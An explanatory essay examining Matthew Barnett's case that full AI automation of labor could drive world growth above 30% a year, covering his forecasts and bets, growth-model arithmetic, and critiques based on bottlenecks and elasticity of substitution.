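# Matthew Barnett's case that full labor automation would produce explosive economic growth

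## What Barnett claims, and the economics needed to follow it

Matthew Barnett argues that AI could cause explosive economic growth once machines can replace human workers in every task, including physical tasks. This condition is called full automation. In writing about AI and the economy, explosive growth usually means that gross world product grows by 30% or more a year, about ten times today's rate. Gross world product is the inflation-adjusted value of everything the world economy produces in a year.

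Barnett has a computer science degree from UC Berkeley and was a researcher at Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI. He is now a co-founder of Mechanize, which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel introduced as a company dedicated to automating all work when he interviewed two other founders, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil. Barnett therefore has a financial stake in the future he predicts, though he made the prediction about two years before the company existed.

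Barnett makes his case mainly in *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI*, an Epoch AI essay from May 2023. In 2025 he followed it with two Epoch newsletters, one on remote work and one on wages, and wrote a third with Erdil. Erdil and Besiroglu wrote Epoch's long 2023 review of the subject, *Explosive growth from AI automation*, and thank Barnett in it.

### The claim and its conditions

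In 2023, Barnett thought it likely that AI able to substitute for human labor "could drastically increase the growth rate of the economy", unless the world coordinated to slow AI-driven growth. He also expected physical bottlenecks to stop the acceleration eventually, though perhaps only at "an extremely high level of growth by current standards". A bottleneck is a scarce input or task that limits output no matter how abundant everything else becomes.

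Elsewhere in the same Epoch AI essay, he wrote that automating "the majority of important tasks" would be enough to raise growth at least tenfold. This weaker condition makes the claim harder to defend than it is for full automation, because a few tasks that remain unautomated might limit the gains from automating the rest.

Barnett and his Epoch colleagues expected the acceleration to spread across many firms and laboratories. They gave a less than 20% chance to one AI system improving itself until it overpowers everyone else, and Barnett's argument does not require such a system. In a March 2025 podcast with Erdil about their disagreements, Barnett similarly said that most of the value would come from AIs doing ordinary work such as extracting resources, manufacturing and routine maintenance, and much less from brilliant artificial scientists.

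This argument is about what would happen if the technology existed. Someone could accept the economics and still expect the technology to arrive in 2100 or never. Barnett is not certain of the economics himself. In the podcast, he said he was only 70 to 80% sure that a system as good as humans at everything and cheap to run would lead to growth above 30%.

An economy growing at 30% a year doubles in about 2.6 years and is nearly 14 times larger after a decade. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, put world growth at about 3% a year. At that rate, an economy doubles in 23 years and grows by about a third in a decade. No large economy is known to have sustained growth anywhere near 30%. The fastest national growth on record comes from poorer countries catching up by adopting technology that already exists elsewhere. China, the best-known case, grew by roughly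 10% a year for three decades from about 1980, doubling about every seven years.

Claims about the economy's eventual size are easy to confuse with claims about its growth rate. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) call a tenfold increase in GDP "a very conservative estimate" of what full automation could do. That increase would require average growth of about 30% a year if it took nine years, but only 8% if it took thirty.

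### When he expects it

At the start of 2022, Barnett was known for expecting transformative AI to be a long way off. That March, in tweets reproduced in Cold Takes' *Replies to Ancient Tweets*, he criticized a well-known forecast of transformative AI for assuming that hardware and algorithms would keep improving quickly for many decades. A month later, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, Barnett and Besiroglu offered to bet up to $1,000 at even odds against people who thought the decisive years had already begun. They bet that AI would reach no more than one of seven milestones by the start of 2026. The milestones included a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad and a robot that could reliably wash and put away dishes. Barnett wrote in a comment that he saw a huge gap between doing well on a handful of benchmarks and reshaping the economy. He conceded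 the bet in March 2023, and Besiroglu did so that December.

Barnett had already revised his view publicly in December 2022, in *Updating my AI timelines*. He wrote that he had overestimated how hard it would be for language models to reason reliably through many steps, and that using ChatGPT had helped change his mind. He also cut his estimate of how long regulation would delay the economic effects from 20 years to between 3 and 10. His median date for the first year of economic growth above 30%, or something of comparable significance, was now 2047, with about 2035 the most likely single year.

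In the May 2023 essay, Barnett moved his median date for transformative AI to 2045 and the most likely year to 2029, and gave a 47% chance that it would arrive before 2043. The median is sixteen years later than the most likely year because he left a substantial chance that regulation, war or error on his part would push the date back by decades. Without such delays, he expected transformative AI within 15 years. The 47% covers more than explosive growth, because his definition of transformative AI also included a year in which world energy consumption exceeded its previous peak by 30%, and a catastrophe that left fewer than a billion humans alive.

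In the 2025 podcast, Erdil and Barnett used a lower threshold: growth above 5% for a couple of years in a row, in the United States or perhaps the world. Barnett's median was 10 to 15 years away, and Erdil's was about 35. For 30% growth, Barnett said 20 years or slightly more, which is again the mid-2040s. His forecast for 30% growth therefore hardly changed between the end of 2022 and 2025, even though AI progressed very fast in that period. He thought the necessary capabilities might well arrive in 10 to 15 years or sooner, but he kept the later date because he was doubtful about their effect on growth.

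Erdil expected a longer wait for a different reason. He thought models had improved enormously at mathematics and programming but far less at planning, adapting and carrying out simple tasks competently, which most jobs depend on. His forecast also spread widely around its median. In a separate essay for Epoch AI, he gave about a 30% chance that remote work would be fully automated within ten years. The two men later founded a company together, although their estimates of the wait differed by a factor of two or three.

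### Two bets at four to one

Barnett bet money on the forecast twice in 2023. The first bet is with Ted Sanders, who saw very little chance that AI would greatly speed up growth by 2043. The other is with the economist Bryan Caplan, who expects building permits and other political obstacles to get in the way. Caplan's *Explosive Growth Bet* sets out the terms of both.

| | Sanders bet | Caplan bet |
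|---|---|---|
| Barnett's stake | $1,000 | $500 |
| Opponent's stake | $4,000 | $2,000 |
| Deadline | January 1, 2043 | January 1, 2043 |
| Barnett wins if | real gross world product exceeds 130% of its previous yearly peak, or world primary energy consumption does | real gross world product exceeds 130% of its previous yearly peak |

The loser pays what those sums would be worth if someone had invested them in American shares in July 2023. The bet with Sanders uses a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index, and the bet with Caplan uses the index itself. The payments are tied to shares because $2,000 will be a trivial amount by 2043 if Barnett is right. Growth is measured from the previous peak so that a rebound from a slump doesn't count. In his commentary, Caplan describes output more than doubling in a year, but the terms require much less than that.

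Let p be the probability that Barnett wins. Against Sanders he expects to gain 4,000 × p and to lose 1,000 × (1 − p). These are equal when p is 0.2, as they are with Caplan's stakes, so anyone who puts the chance above 20% should be willing to take Barnett's side. If explosive growth also raised share prices sharply, the break-even point in dollars would be lower. The bets therefore do not show that Barnett thinks explosive growth by 2043 is more likely than not. He put the probability at 47% for the same deadline, under a broader definition.

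Other people have given similar odds. On the public forecasting site Metaculus, 43 forecasters gave Caplan an 85% chance in *Will Bryan Caplan win his bet* (2024), leaving 15% for Barnett. In August 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho, again at four to one. The terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) require US output per person to rise at least 15% above its earlier peak within a year, by the end of 2033. Compared with Barnett's bet, this requires half the growth rate, in a single country, with a deadline nine years earlier.

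### Inputs, output and returns

Growth economists describe an economy with a production function, a formula that gives output from the amounts of labor, capital and other inputs. Here is a simple one:

Y = A × √(K × L)

Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings, computer chips), L is labor and A is the level of technology. If capital and labor are each 100 units and A is 1, output is 100. Doubling the capital raises output only to 141, and doubling output takes four times the capital. Each additional machine adds less output than the one before because the same number of workers has more machines to run.

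Capital is an accumulable input, meaning that people can increase its stock by investing output in it. Suppose that people in this economy invest 20% of output every year and that 10% of the capital wears out annually. In the first year they add 20 units of capital and lose 10, so the economy grows. When capital reaches 400, output is 200, and investment and wear are both 40, so growth stops. If labor and technology stay constant, a higher savings rate raises the level of output at which growth stops but can't sustain growth indefinitely. Land, by contrast, is the classic fixed factor, an input that investment cannot readily increase.

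Returns to scale describe how output changes when a given set of inputs all rise in the same proportion. Doubling capital and labor together doubles output from 100 to 200, so returns to those two inputs are constant. Davidson explains that if you copied every factory along with its workers, you could make everything a second time. Nobody has to copy the technology, because any number of factories can use the same design at once. The economist Paul Romer made this property of ideas central to growth theory. If technology doubles as well, output in the example rises to 400. Doubling all three inputs more than doubles output, so returns to capital, labor and technology together are increasing.

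Much of the dispute over Barnett's claim depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input replaces another. In the table, labor stays at 100 and capital rises a hundredfold under three different formulas.

| Elasticity of substitution | Formula | Output, capital 100 | Output, capital 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 / (1/K + 1/L) | 100 | 198 |
| 1 | √(K × L) | 100 | 1,000 |
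| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | (K + L) / 2 | 100 | 5,050 |

When the elasticity is below 1, the scarcer input limits output. In the top row, output cannot rise above 200 while labor stays at 100, no matter how much capital is added. In the bottom row, a machine can do whatever a worker does, so the ten-thousandth unit of capital adds as much output as the first. Anyone who predicts full automation is claiming that the economy can move to the bottom row.

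Economists call a one-time rise in output a level effect. If a new technology lifts output by half over ten years, growth runs about four percentage points higher during the decade and then falls back to its old rate. A large level effect that comes fast enough looks like explosive growth while it lasts. It could also win Barnett's bets, which require only one year of output above 130% of the previous peak, whatever happens afterwards.

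### Why growth sped up, and why it stopped speeding up

Steady growth of 2 or 3% a year is recent. In the historical estimates Davidson uses, world growth first exceeded 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. The first tenfold increase in the growth rate took more than six thousand years, and the next took about five hundred. If simple curves that fit this record are extended forward, they reach 30% a year within a few decades, and one of them reaches infinity by 2047.

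Davidson's explanation is based on population growth. For most of history, more output meant more food, and more food meant more surviving children. Labor could therefore accumulate, just as capital could. More people also had more ideas, so technology accumulated too. Because labor, capital and technology together had increasing returns, each round of growth made the next one faster.

The evidence for this account is decent but mixed. The economist Michael Kremer compared five regions that had long been isolated from one another. Their ranking by technology in 1500 exactly matched their ranking by population in 10,000 BCE, which is what we would expect if more people produce more ideas. But growth around the industrial revolution was faster than a smooth process of this kind would suggest, and most studies of very long-run growth favor a single structural change at about that time. Data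 for the ancient world are also poor. Davidson concludes that increasing returns probably played an important part but were not the full explanation.

From about 1880, rising output in the richest countries raised incomes instead of population, because people had fewer children as they grew richer. Demographers call this the demographic transition. Capital and technology could still accumulate, but the returns to these alone were too weak to keep growth accelerating. Output per person in the leading economies has grown at about 2% a year since 1900, and even holding that pace has required an exponentially growing research effort. Barnett gives the same explanation in his Epoch AI essay but dates the slowdown to the middle of the twentieth century. The dates are compatible because he is looking at the whole world, where population growth stayed high for much longer than in the rich countries.

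Neither author thinks that the old acceleration will return by itself. The curve that reaches infinity in 2047 is not a forecast, because it assumes a link between output and population that no longer exists. AI could restore the link in another form, since an economy with AI workers could again turn additional output into additional labor. A factory can make computer chips far faster than a family can raise a child, and copying software costs almost nothing.

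## How replacing labor could push growth above 30%

Barnett's 2023 argument starts from the premise that AI workers could multiply as fast as factories can make the chips to run them. As their numbers grew, these workers would come up with new ideas, including ways to improve their own software.

Barnett also gives a version of the argument that assumes no new ideas. It uses researcher Joseph Carlsmith's estimate that the human brain performs about 10^15 arithmetic operations a second, and assumes that software could do a person's work with the same amount of computation. In his Epoch AI essay, Barnett calculates that an economy paying 2023 prices for computation would then grow by more than 30% a year if it put about 45% of its output into new computing hardware. By comparison, the United States puts about a sixth of its output into capital investment of every kind.

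*Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) gives three arguments for explosive growth. First, AI workers could multiply fast enough to drive it by themselves. Second, growth could speed up technological progress, which would speed up growth further. Third, if machines took over most work within a few years, output would rise enough to make growth explosive during those years, even if growth then stopped.

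### Buying workers

The growth of the AI workforce is the easiest of these to put into numbers. Here is the production function from the previous section in a more general form:

Y = A × K^a × L^(1−a)

If a is 0.4, 1% more capital adds 0.4% to output and 1% more labor adds 0.6%. Under full automation, labor (L) includes both people and AI workers. Firms can increase L by paying a price q for each worker-equivalent, which is enough chips, software and machinery to do what an average worker does.

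Let s_K be the share of output that the economy invests in ordinary capital, and s_L the share it spends on AI workers. Each year it adds s_K × Y of capital and s_L × Y / q workers. If workers multiply faster than capital, each unit of capital produces more, so capital starts growing faster too. Eventually both grow at the same rate, with L/K equal to (s_L / q) / s_K. Capital grows at s_K × Y/K minus depreciation, and Y/K equals A × (L/K)^(1−a). Substituting for L/K gives:

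growth + depreciation = A × s_K^a × (s_L / q)^(1−a)

No term on the right-hand side of the equation shrinks as the economy grows. With only human workers, each new machine adds less output than the one before, so growth from investment fades. Full automation avoids this slowdown because investment can add automated workers along with the machines.

As an illustration, take an economy with $150,000 of output and $450,000 of capital per worker, and let a be 0.4. It invests 15% of output in capital and 15% in AI workers, and 10% of both wears out each year. Without AI workers, putting the whole 30% into capital would only replace what wore out, and growth would be zero unless technology improved. With AI workers, growth depends heavily on their price:

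| Price of one AI worker-equivalent (illustrative) | Long-run growth per year |
|---|---|
| $115,000 | 1% |
| $50,000 | 9% |
| $14,000 | 30% |
| $10,000 | 39% |

If each AI worker costs $10,000, it ends up with only $10,000 of capital and produces about $33,000 a year. That is much less than a person produces in this economy today, but more than the worker and its equipment cost together. The estimate assumes the formula still holds when capital per worker falls to a forty-fifth of its starting value, and no economist has tested a production function over anything like that range.

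Erdil and Besiroglu use an exponent of 0.7 on labor and divide investment between capital and AI workers to maximize growth. They find that growth exceeds 30% if an AI worker costs less than $150,000 × s^(10/7), where s is the total share of output invested. If s is 20%, the limit is about $15,000. They estimate that an AI worker would cost $15,000, based on Carlsmith's figure and 2023 chip prices.

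This $15,000 estimate looks too low for a purchase price. It assumes a $30,000 chip that runs for three years at 40% of its rated speed and uses $30,000 of electricity. Such a chip would do the work of 1.6 people, so the total cost would be $37,500 per worker. The estimate is closer to the cost of one year's use. Falling hardware prices make the error less important. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a halving about every two and a half years, which would close the gap in three or four years.

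Other uncertainties are larger. If the brain performs ten times as many operations as Carlsmith's best guess, which he considers possible, the economy would have to invest its entire output to reach 30% growth at 2023 prices. Erdil and Besiroglu also leave out the cost of robots, and they estimate that a good industrial one costs around $100,000. The top row of the table shows what happens if every $15,000 AI worker needs such a robot. Many wouldn't need one, and robots would probably get cheaper as production grew. Still, for physical work, the case for 30% growth depends at least as much on robot prices as on chip prices.

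Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, get a lower figure. They simulate economies in which machines take over every task within 20 years or within five. Once labor is no longer scarce, growth settles at 18% a year, compared with about 2% in their business-as-usual scenario. Growth is no higher because they assume that a dollar's worth of machines produces only 50 cents of output a year, a conventional value that they did not derive from the cost of AI. Low saving is not the cause, since people in the model end up saving 56% of output. In the illustrative economy above, machines and AI workers would be that unproductive if an AI worker cost about $72,000. If a dollar's worth produced 74 cents, Korinek and Suh's formula would give 30% growth.

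### When growth feeds on itself

So far technology has been held constant, but a larger economy can pay for more research, and better technology makes all its workers and machines more productive. Whether growth then accelerates depends on two numbers. The first, r, is the returns to research, meaning the percentage by which technology rises in the long run when research input rises by 1%. The economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues estimated r at about 0.32 for the United States. The second, c, is the share of output that goes to fixed factors such as land.

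Suppose output rises by 1%, and spending on capital, AI workers and research rises with it. In the long run the extra capital and workers add (1 − c)% to output, because the fixed factors have not grown. The extra research adds r%. If r is greater than c, the total is more than the original 1%, so each round of growth is larger than the last. Erdil and Besiroglu derive the same condition in a different form. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, reach an equivalent condition and put the natural resource share below 0.05, well under an r of 0.32. If r exceeds c, output in the model becomes infinite on a definite date. That can't happen, so the model must stop applying before then.

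Samuel Hammond thinks results like this rest on a knife-edge assumption. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), he points out that investment alone sustains growth only if returns to the inputs that can be accumulated are exactly constant. Growth eventually dies out if returns are slightly lower, while output accelerates toward infinity if they are slightly higher.

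He is right about where the model ends up if technology never improves, but it can take a long time to get there. If land has a 5% share in the illustrative economy and AI workers cost $10,000, growth starts at 39% and falls below 30% only after capital and the AI workforce have grown about sixtyfold, which takes around 12 years. With steady technological progress, growth does not die out. Trammell and Korinek show that long-run growth equals the rate of technological progress divided by the share of the fixed factors. Today labor is in effect a fixed factor with a share of about two-thirds, so progress of 1% a year gives growth of 1.5%. If only land were fixed, at 5%, the same progress would give growth of 20%. Once research responds to growth, acceleration requires only that r exceed c, which is true over a broad range of values.

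Hammond's doubts about r are harder to answer. He expects the 0.32 to drift toward zero unless there is a major breakthrough, and cites Bloom and his colleagues' finding that American research productivity halves every 13 years. Their estimate of r already includes that decline, so r would have to fall further, to less than a sixth of its present value, to stop the acceleration. But nobody has measured r in an economy with a thousand times today's research effort. Trammell and Korinek discuss models in which extra researchers soon stop helping because some experiments have to wait for the results of others.

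Hammond also argues that rich countries are rich because of their technology and institutions rather than accumulated inputs. His evidence is that migrants to the United States immediately close 40% or more of the pay gap with Americans. This seems to mean that workers become far more productive in a well-run economy, and that AI workers built there would have the same advantage. He expects AI to speed up growth, perhaps dramatically, but only for a time, and he struggles to imagine 30% "on a sustained basis". His view does not rule out a single year of such growth, which is all Barnett needs to win his bets.

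### A one-time jump, and the overall odds

Erdil and Besiroglu's argument from rapid automation requires only a large one-time rise in the level of output. In their main example, people keep a tenth of all tasks, machines do the rest in almost unlimited quantity, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5. Output then rises a hundredfold. Growth averages 30% a year or more if that rise takes less than about 18 years, but only 6% if it takes 80. They think automation would take at most 30 to 40 years. A hundredfold rise over 40 years averages 12% a year, though they expect much of it to come near the end, when machines take over the last tasks holding back the rest.

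They consider this argument weaker than the other two, partly because "almost unlimited" machine labor requires an enormous number of chips. Trammell and Korinek estimate that the Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers if software were as efficient as the brain. The total computing power of Nvidia's chips has doubled about every ten months for six years. If that continued, the chips could run 165 million virtual workers, the size of the American labor force, in a little over three years.

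After weighing nine objections, Erdil and Besiroglu call explosive growth this century "about as likely as not" if AI can do nearly all work. By this they mean a probability between 33% and 66%, and they consider anything below 20% unreasonably low. They judge five of the objections "unlikely" to prevent explosive growth, meaning that each has a 10 to 33% chance of doing so. If each had a 20% chance and they were independent, the probability that none of the five succeeded would be about a third. Erdil and Besiroglu expect the objections to succeed or fail together to some extent, which raises that probability.

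The review also gives about even odds that widespread automation and explosive growth will both happen by 2100, while the summary in Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* puts the odds at "slightly better than even". These figures are consistent with the review's estimate for growth conditional on automation only if automation this century is assumed to be very likely. Barnett was more confident two years later, when he gave 70 to 80% for cheap AI as good as humans at everything.

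### Ordinary work or research?

Erdil and Barnett argued in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (Epoch AI, 2025) that AI will add more to growth by doing ordinary work than through science. Many people in the AI industry disagree and expect the economic benefits to come mainly through science.

American labor productivity grew by about 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022. Erdil and Barnett attribute 0.4 percentage points of this, or about 20%, to public and private research and development. About half came from giving workers more capital, and much of the rest from better management, learning on the job and the spread of existing knowledge. The labor elasticity of output is about 0.6, so 1% more labor raises output by about 0.6%. Erdil and Barnett think this is probably about five times the effect of 1% more research.

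These figures describe research at its present scale, so we can infer little from them about what would happen if AI multiplied it a thousandfold. Erdil and Barnett accept that a technology used only to automate research would probably add at least a few percentage points a year to growth. Their figures also lower r, because Bloom and his colleagues credit all technological progress to research, while Erdil and Barnett credit research with only half. That would put r nearer 0.16, still three times the share of natural resources.

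Trammell and Korinek's theory supports the emphasis on ordinary work. If production still needed people, output could grow only about as fast as technology, as though c were 1, and growth would accelerate only if r were above 1. They conclude that automating production would raise growth dramatically under almost any standard assumptions, while automating research alone might not. They add that automating research could still bring a burst of rapid progress that hastens the automation of everything else.

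Erdil and Barnett also doubt that research will be automated first. Of 14 tasks that medical scientists perform, they judged that only six required abstract reasoning alone. The others involve work such as handling tissue samples and directing studies. An AI that could do all 14 tasks could already do most other jobs.

AI research may be an exception, since it needs no tissue samples. Chan, Winter and colleagues, including Hammond and Korinek, think companies may well automate it before most other work (*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, 2026). It is mostly digital, it has many clear measures of success, and AI companies know it better than any other job. AI researchers also earn enough to make even an expensive substitute worth buying, and few regulations protect their jobs. One excellent idea can make up for many bad ones, so the work demands less reliability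 than surgery does. Governments might also want automated research for military reasons, even if automating shops and offices would add more to GDP.

Estimates differ on how much automated AI research would speed up AI progress. Erdil and Barnett thought a dramatic effect unlikely, because researchers need computing power for experiments as well as ideas. If computing power and ideas substitute for each other no more easily than capital and labor do in American manufacturing, where one estimate of the elasticity is 0.7, they expect any software-driven acceleration to end before software becomes ten times as efficient. They also noted that programming tools had so far brought research only marginal gains. Chan and colleagues cite more favorable estimates, which put the returns to research on AI software (a different quantity from the 0.32 for the whole economy) between 1.2 and 1.9. If these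 returns stayed that high and nothing else interfered, full automation would make AI progress ten times faster within about a year and a half. They describe the evidence on whether computing power would limit this acceleration as mixed.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides some direct evidence. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Lorica (2026) summarizes the findings in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Anthropic's models are improving on well-defined tasks at about twice their previous pace, and METR tentatively attributes 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous pace depending on the benchmarks used, and it is 1.4 times when METR includes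 models from other companies. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

A doubling is more than the marginal gain that Erdil and Barnett had seen from earlier tools, and it came before AI could do all of a researcher's job. This counts against their doubts, but not decisively, because they mainly doubted that software could drive an explosion on a fixed stock of chips, and Anthropic's stock was not fixed. A process that stalls after a few doublings would also look like this at the start, though METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

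AI models could improve at twice the old pace while the economy kept growing at 2 or 3% a year, because output depends on how much work machines take over. Trammell and Korinek, using data up to 2025, found no sign that economic growth was speeding up. Faster AI research could bring full automation sooner, but growth after that would still depend on what it cost to build another AI worker.

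## What happens if some tasks still need people

If machines take over most work but some tasks still need people, those tasks could limit how much the economy gains from automating the rest. This bottleneck objection challenges Barnett's claim that automating most of the important tasks would be enough for explosive growth, but not his claim about full automation.

Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017) set out the theory in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, starting from an observation that the economist William Baumol made in 1967. When productivity rises quickly in some sectors and slowly in others, spending tends to shift toward the slow ones. Farming has become so productive that it now makes up only 1 or 2% of American GDP, while many services have grown as a share of the economy. This shift, called the Baumol effect, makes overall growth depend more and more on work that is "essential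 and yet hard to improve".

### When people keep a tenth of the work

Suppose people keep a tenth of all tasks, measured by value, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, so that one task is a poor replacement for another. If output today is 1 and machines multiply the output of all the other tasks by m, total output becomes:

Y = 1 / (0.1 + 0.9/m)

| Output of the automated tasks (m) | Total output | Share of spending on human tasks |
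|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10% |
| 10 | 5.3 | 53% |
| 100 | 9.2 | 92% |
| Unlimited | 10 | 100% |

Automation can never raise total output more than tenfold. The last column shows the Baumol effect, in which nearly all spending goes to the tasks people still do as automated goods become cheap. If the tenfold rise takes ten years, growth averages 26% a year. After that, the economy grows only as fast as the human tasks do.

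The example assumes that nobody changes jobs. If everyone moved into the remaining tenth of tasks, each task would have ten times as many people and the limit would rise from 10 to 100. Erdil and Besiroglu got a hundredfold rise this way, with the same tenth of tasks left to people and the same elasticity. The limit is also very sensitive to the elasticity. If workers don't move, it is about 2.7 at an elasticity of 0.3 and 1,000 at 0.75. At an elasticity of 1 or above, there is no limit.

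The human share of tasks could also keep shrinking. Aghion and colleagues describe an economy in which firms automate a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year, so that automation approaches 100% but never reaches it. This economy grows at a steady rate. In their example, workers still earn about two-thirds of all income while doing an ever smaller share of the tasks. With an elasticity of 0.5, their formula implies growth of 2% a year if firms automate 1% of the remaining tasks annually. Growth of 30% would require firms to automate about 12% annually, and investment would have to keep up. So partial automation could produce explosive growth for a while, but only if it advanced much faster than it has in the past.

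### Barnett's study of remote work

In a 2025 newsletter for Epoch AI, Barnett studied partial automation by asking what would happen if AI could do all the work people can do from home with a computer, while robots lagged behind.

To find out how much work that is, he had OpenAI's GPT-4o label every task in O*NET, a database of American occupations. The model labeled 34% of the tasks as remote, and Barnett checked a small random sample by hand. The economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman had earlier estimated that people could do 37% of American jobs entirely from home. Barnett's data look stricter, since the five most important tasks are all remote in only 13% of occupations. He suspects the difference comes from the pandemic, when people accepted remote versions of services they would normally want in person.

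He then put the 34% into a standard production function:

Y = A × [α × R^ρ + (1 − α) × N^ρ]^(1/ρ)

R is the number of remote workers, human or AI, and N is the number of workers in other tasks. The weight α is 0.34, and ρ equals 1 − 1/σ, where σ is the elasticity of substitution between the two kinds of work. Barnett assumed that half of the people AI displaced from remote work would move to other tasks, which raises N by about a quarter.

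The value of σ was much harder to find, and he looked for it in three places:

- **The pandemic.** About a third of American workers switched to remote work, yet GDP fell by only 9.2% between the end of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020. Barnett thinks much of that fall happened because millions of people stopped working altogether. Fitting the formula to American data since 2008 gave him an elasticity of 12.9.
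- **Skilled and unskilled labor.** Remote work tends to be skilled, so the elasticity between skilled and unskilled workers might be similar. A review of 682 estimates found that most were between 1 and 3, but that the true value was probably about 4 because researchers had tended to publish the lower estimates.
- **Food and other goods.** As a pessimistic case, Barnett used an elasticity of 0.5, a value that economists often assume for food and everything else. A starving person has little use for a refrigerator.

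He arrived at a range of 0.5 to 10. The table shows his formula's results for both ends of this range and two values in between, if AI multiplies the amount of remote labor by 100 or 1,000.

| Elasticity | Output with 100 times the remote labor | Output with 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.9 times today's | 1.9 times today's |
| 1 | 5.6 times | 12 times |
| 4 | 26 times | 240 times |
| 10 | 31 times | 300 times |

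At the low end, output nearly doubles, which would mean growth of about 7% a year over a decade. Barnett considers the high end more realistic, although his own forecast is well below it. He thinks a tenfold expansion is probable and a hundredfold one possible. A tenfold expansion over a decade would mean growth of 26% a year, just short of explosive. That expansion would come from automating only a third of tasks, without better robots or any new ideas from AI.

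Multiplying remote labor by 100 to 1,000 would take tens of billions of AI workers. Barnett calculates that ten billion could run on about 250 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, and he thinks the world could have that much computing power in the early 2030s. He assumes each worker needs 10^14 operations a second. In 2023 he used an estimate for the human brain that was ten times higher, which would require ten times as many chips.

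### Can one elasticity describe such a large change?

The table shows that an elasticity slightly above 1, not 10, would be enough for Barnett's tenfold expansion, as long as the elasticity stayed at that level. But economists estimate elasticities from small changes, and an elasticity can fall as the change gets larger.

One critic of the study showed this with a model of two industries. Accounting firms use mostly remote labor and bricklaying firms mostly in-person labor, but both need some of each. Customers switch easily from one product to the other, so when remote labor becomes cheap, accounting expands and output rises quickly. At this stage the elasticity for the whole economy is about 10, as in Barnett's optimistic case. But within each firm, remote workers can hardly replace in-person workers. Once the accounting firms have hired most of the in-person workers, additional remote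 workers add almost nothing to output, which stalls at about 2.3 times its original level.

The critic chose the model's numbers to produce an early stall, so the model doesn't show that one is likely. With other numbers that give nearly the same starting elasticity, output rises fiftyfold. An elasticity of 10 today would therefore be very little evidence of what happens after a thousandfold increase in remote labor.

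The pandemic evidence also has problems that make the elasticity look too high. People took home the tasks that were easiest to do there, so we learn little about tasks like surgery or plumbing. The government also spent heavily to support the economy. Barnett himself mentions that GDP may have fallen only slightly because far more than a third of work could always have been remote, and people went to the office for a modest gain in productivity. He argues that this makes little difference, because AI could then take over more of the economy. But it makes a large difference to the size of the effect. If 60% of tasks were remote and the elasticity were 0.5, his formula would give a rise of a little over fourfold.

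Studies of how easily American industries can replace one purchased input with another often find values close to zero, so 0.5 is not a safe lower limit either.

After the critic contacted him, Barnett corrected an error in his graphs and added the assumption about displaced workers changing jobs. He also warns readers to take the figure of 12.9 with "a huge grain of salt". But he still uses a constant elasticity, so the main criticism stands.

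### Weak links

Charles Jones, who worked with Aghion on the 2017 paper, has since tried to quantify the bottleneck argument. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) call the tasks that hold back output "weak links" and set the elasticity between tasks at 0.3, based partly on a review of studies of capital and labor. They also point out that computers' share of American business income fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3% today, even though computing power grew enormously. We would expect the share to fall if computers were poor substitutes for everything else.

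With this elasticity, even unlimited automation has small effects. Jones and Tonetti estimate that cognitive work accounts for a third of GDP, and that doing all of it with infinite productivity would raise GDP by only 18%. Barnett automates about the same share of the economy and gets a rise of 30 to 300 times in his optimistic case. The difference comes almost entirely from the elasticity. With an elasticity of 0.3, Barnett's formula gives a rise of 50%, which is more than 18% mainly because he lets displaced workers change jobs. Neither Barnett nor Jones and Tonetti have measured the elasticity that matters most here, between AI workers and people doing physical work.

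Jones and Tonetti also simulate what happens as machines take over more tasks. In one simulation, automation continues as it has across American business since 1950, and growth rises only to 2.5% by 2075. In the other, machines improve everywhere as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth then approaches 10% by 2040, and if machines eventually take over every task, income becomes infinite around 2060. Jones (2026) raised the 2040 figure to 13% in slides for a talk called *A.I. and Our Economic Future*.

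These results are preliminary. The historical estimates depend on asking ChatGPT which tasks firms had automated at different dates, a step Jones and Tonetti call "heroic". In their January draft, output in 2060 was 19% higher than it would have been without acceleration. By March the figure was 13%.

In both simulations, full automation leads to explosive growth. If people always keep 3% of tasks, growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people get better at their work. In the slower simulation, the two paths would look the same in economic statistics for about 75 years. Jones and Tonetti therefore agree with Barnett about what full automation would do but disagree about how soon it could happen, because Jones argues that growth will not accelerate much until machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links.

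Coey (2026), replying to the January draft in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that new ideas in the model improve all tasks at once, whereas real companies have strong reasons to work on the bottlenecks. This is a good point, and the Baumol effect strengthens it, because the more people spend on a human task, the more a company can earn by automating it. Coey also argues that decades of data can't capture what AI developers have learned in the past few years, and that the model doesn't let AI speed up its own improvement. He suggests adding digital workers whose numbers grow with investment. That would matter less than it seems, because machines in the model can already replace people completely in any task they do well enough. Coey admits that he has only suggested changes, not built a rival model.

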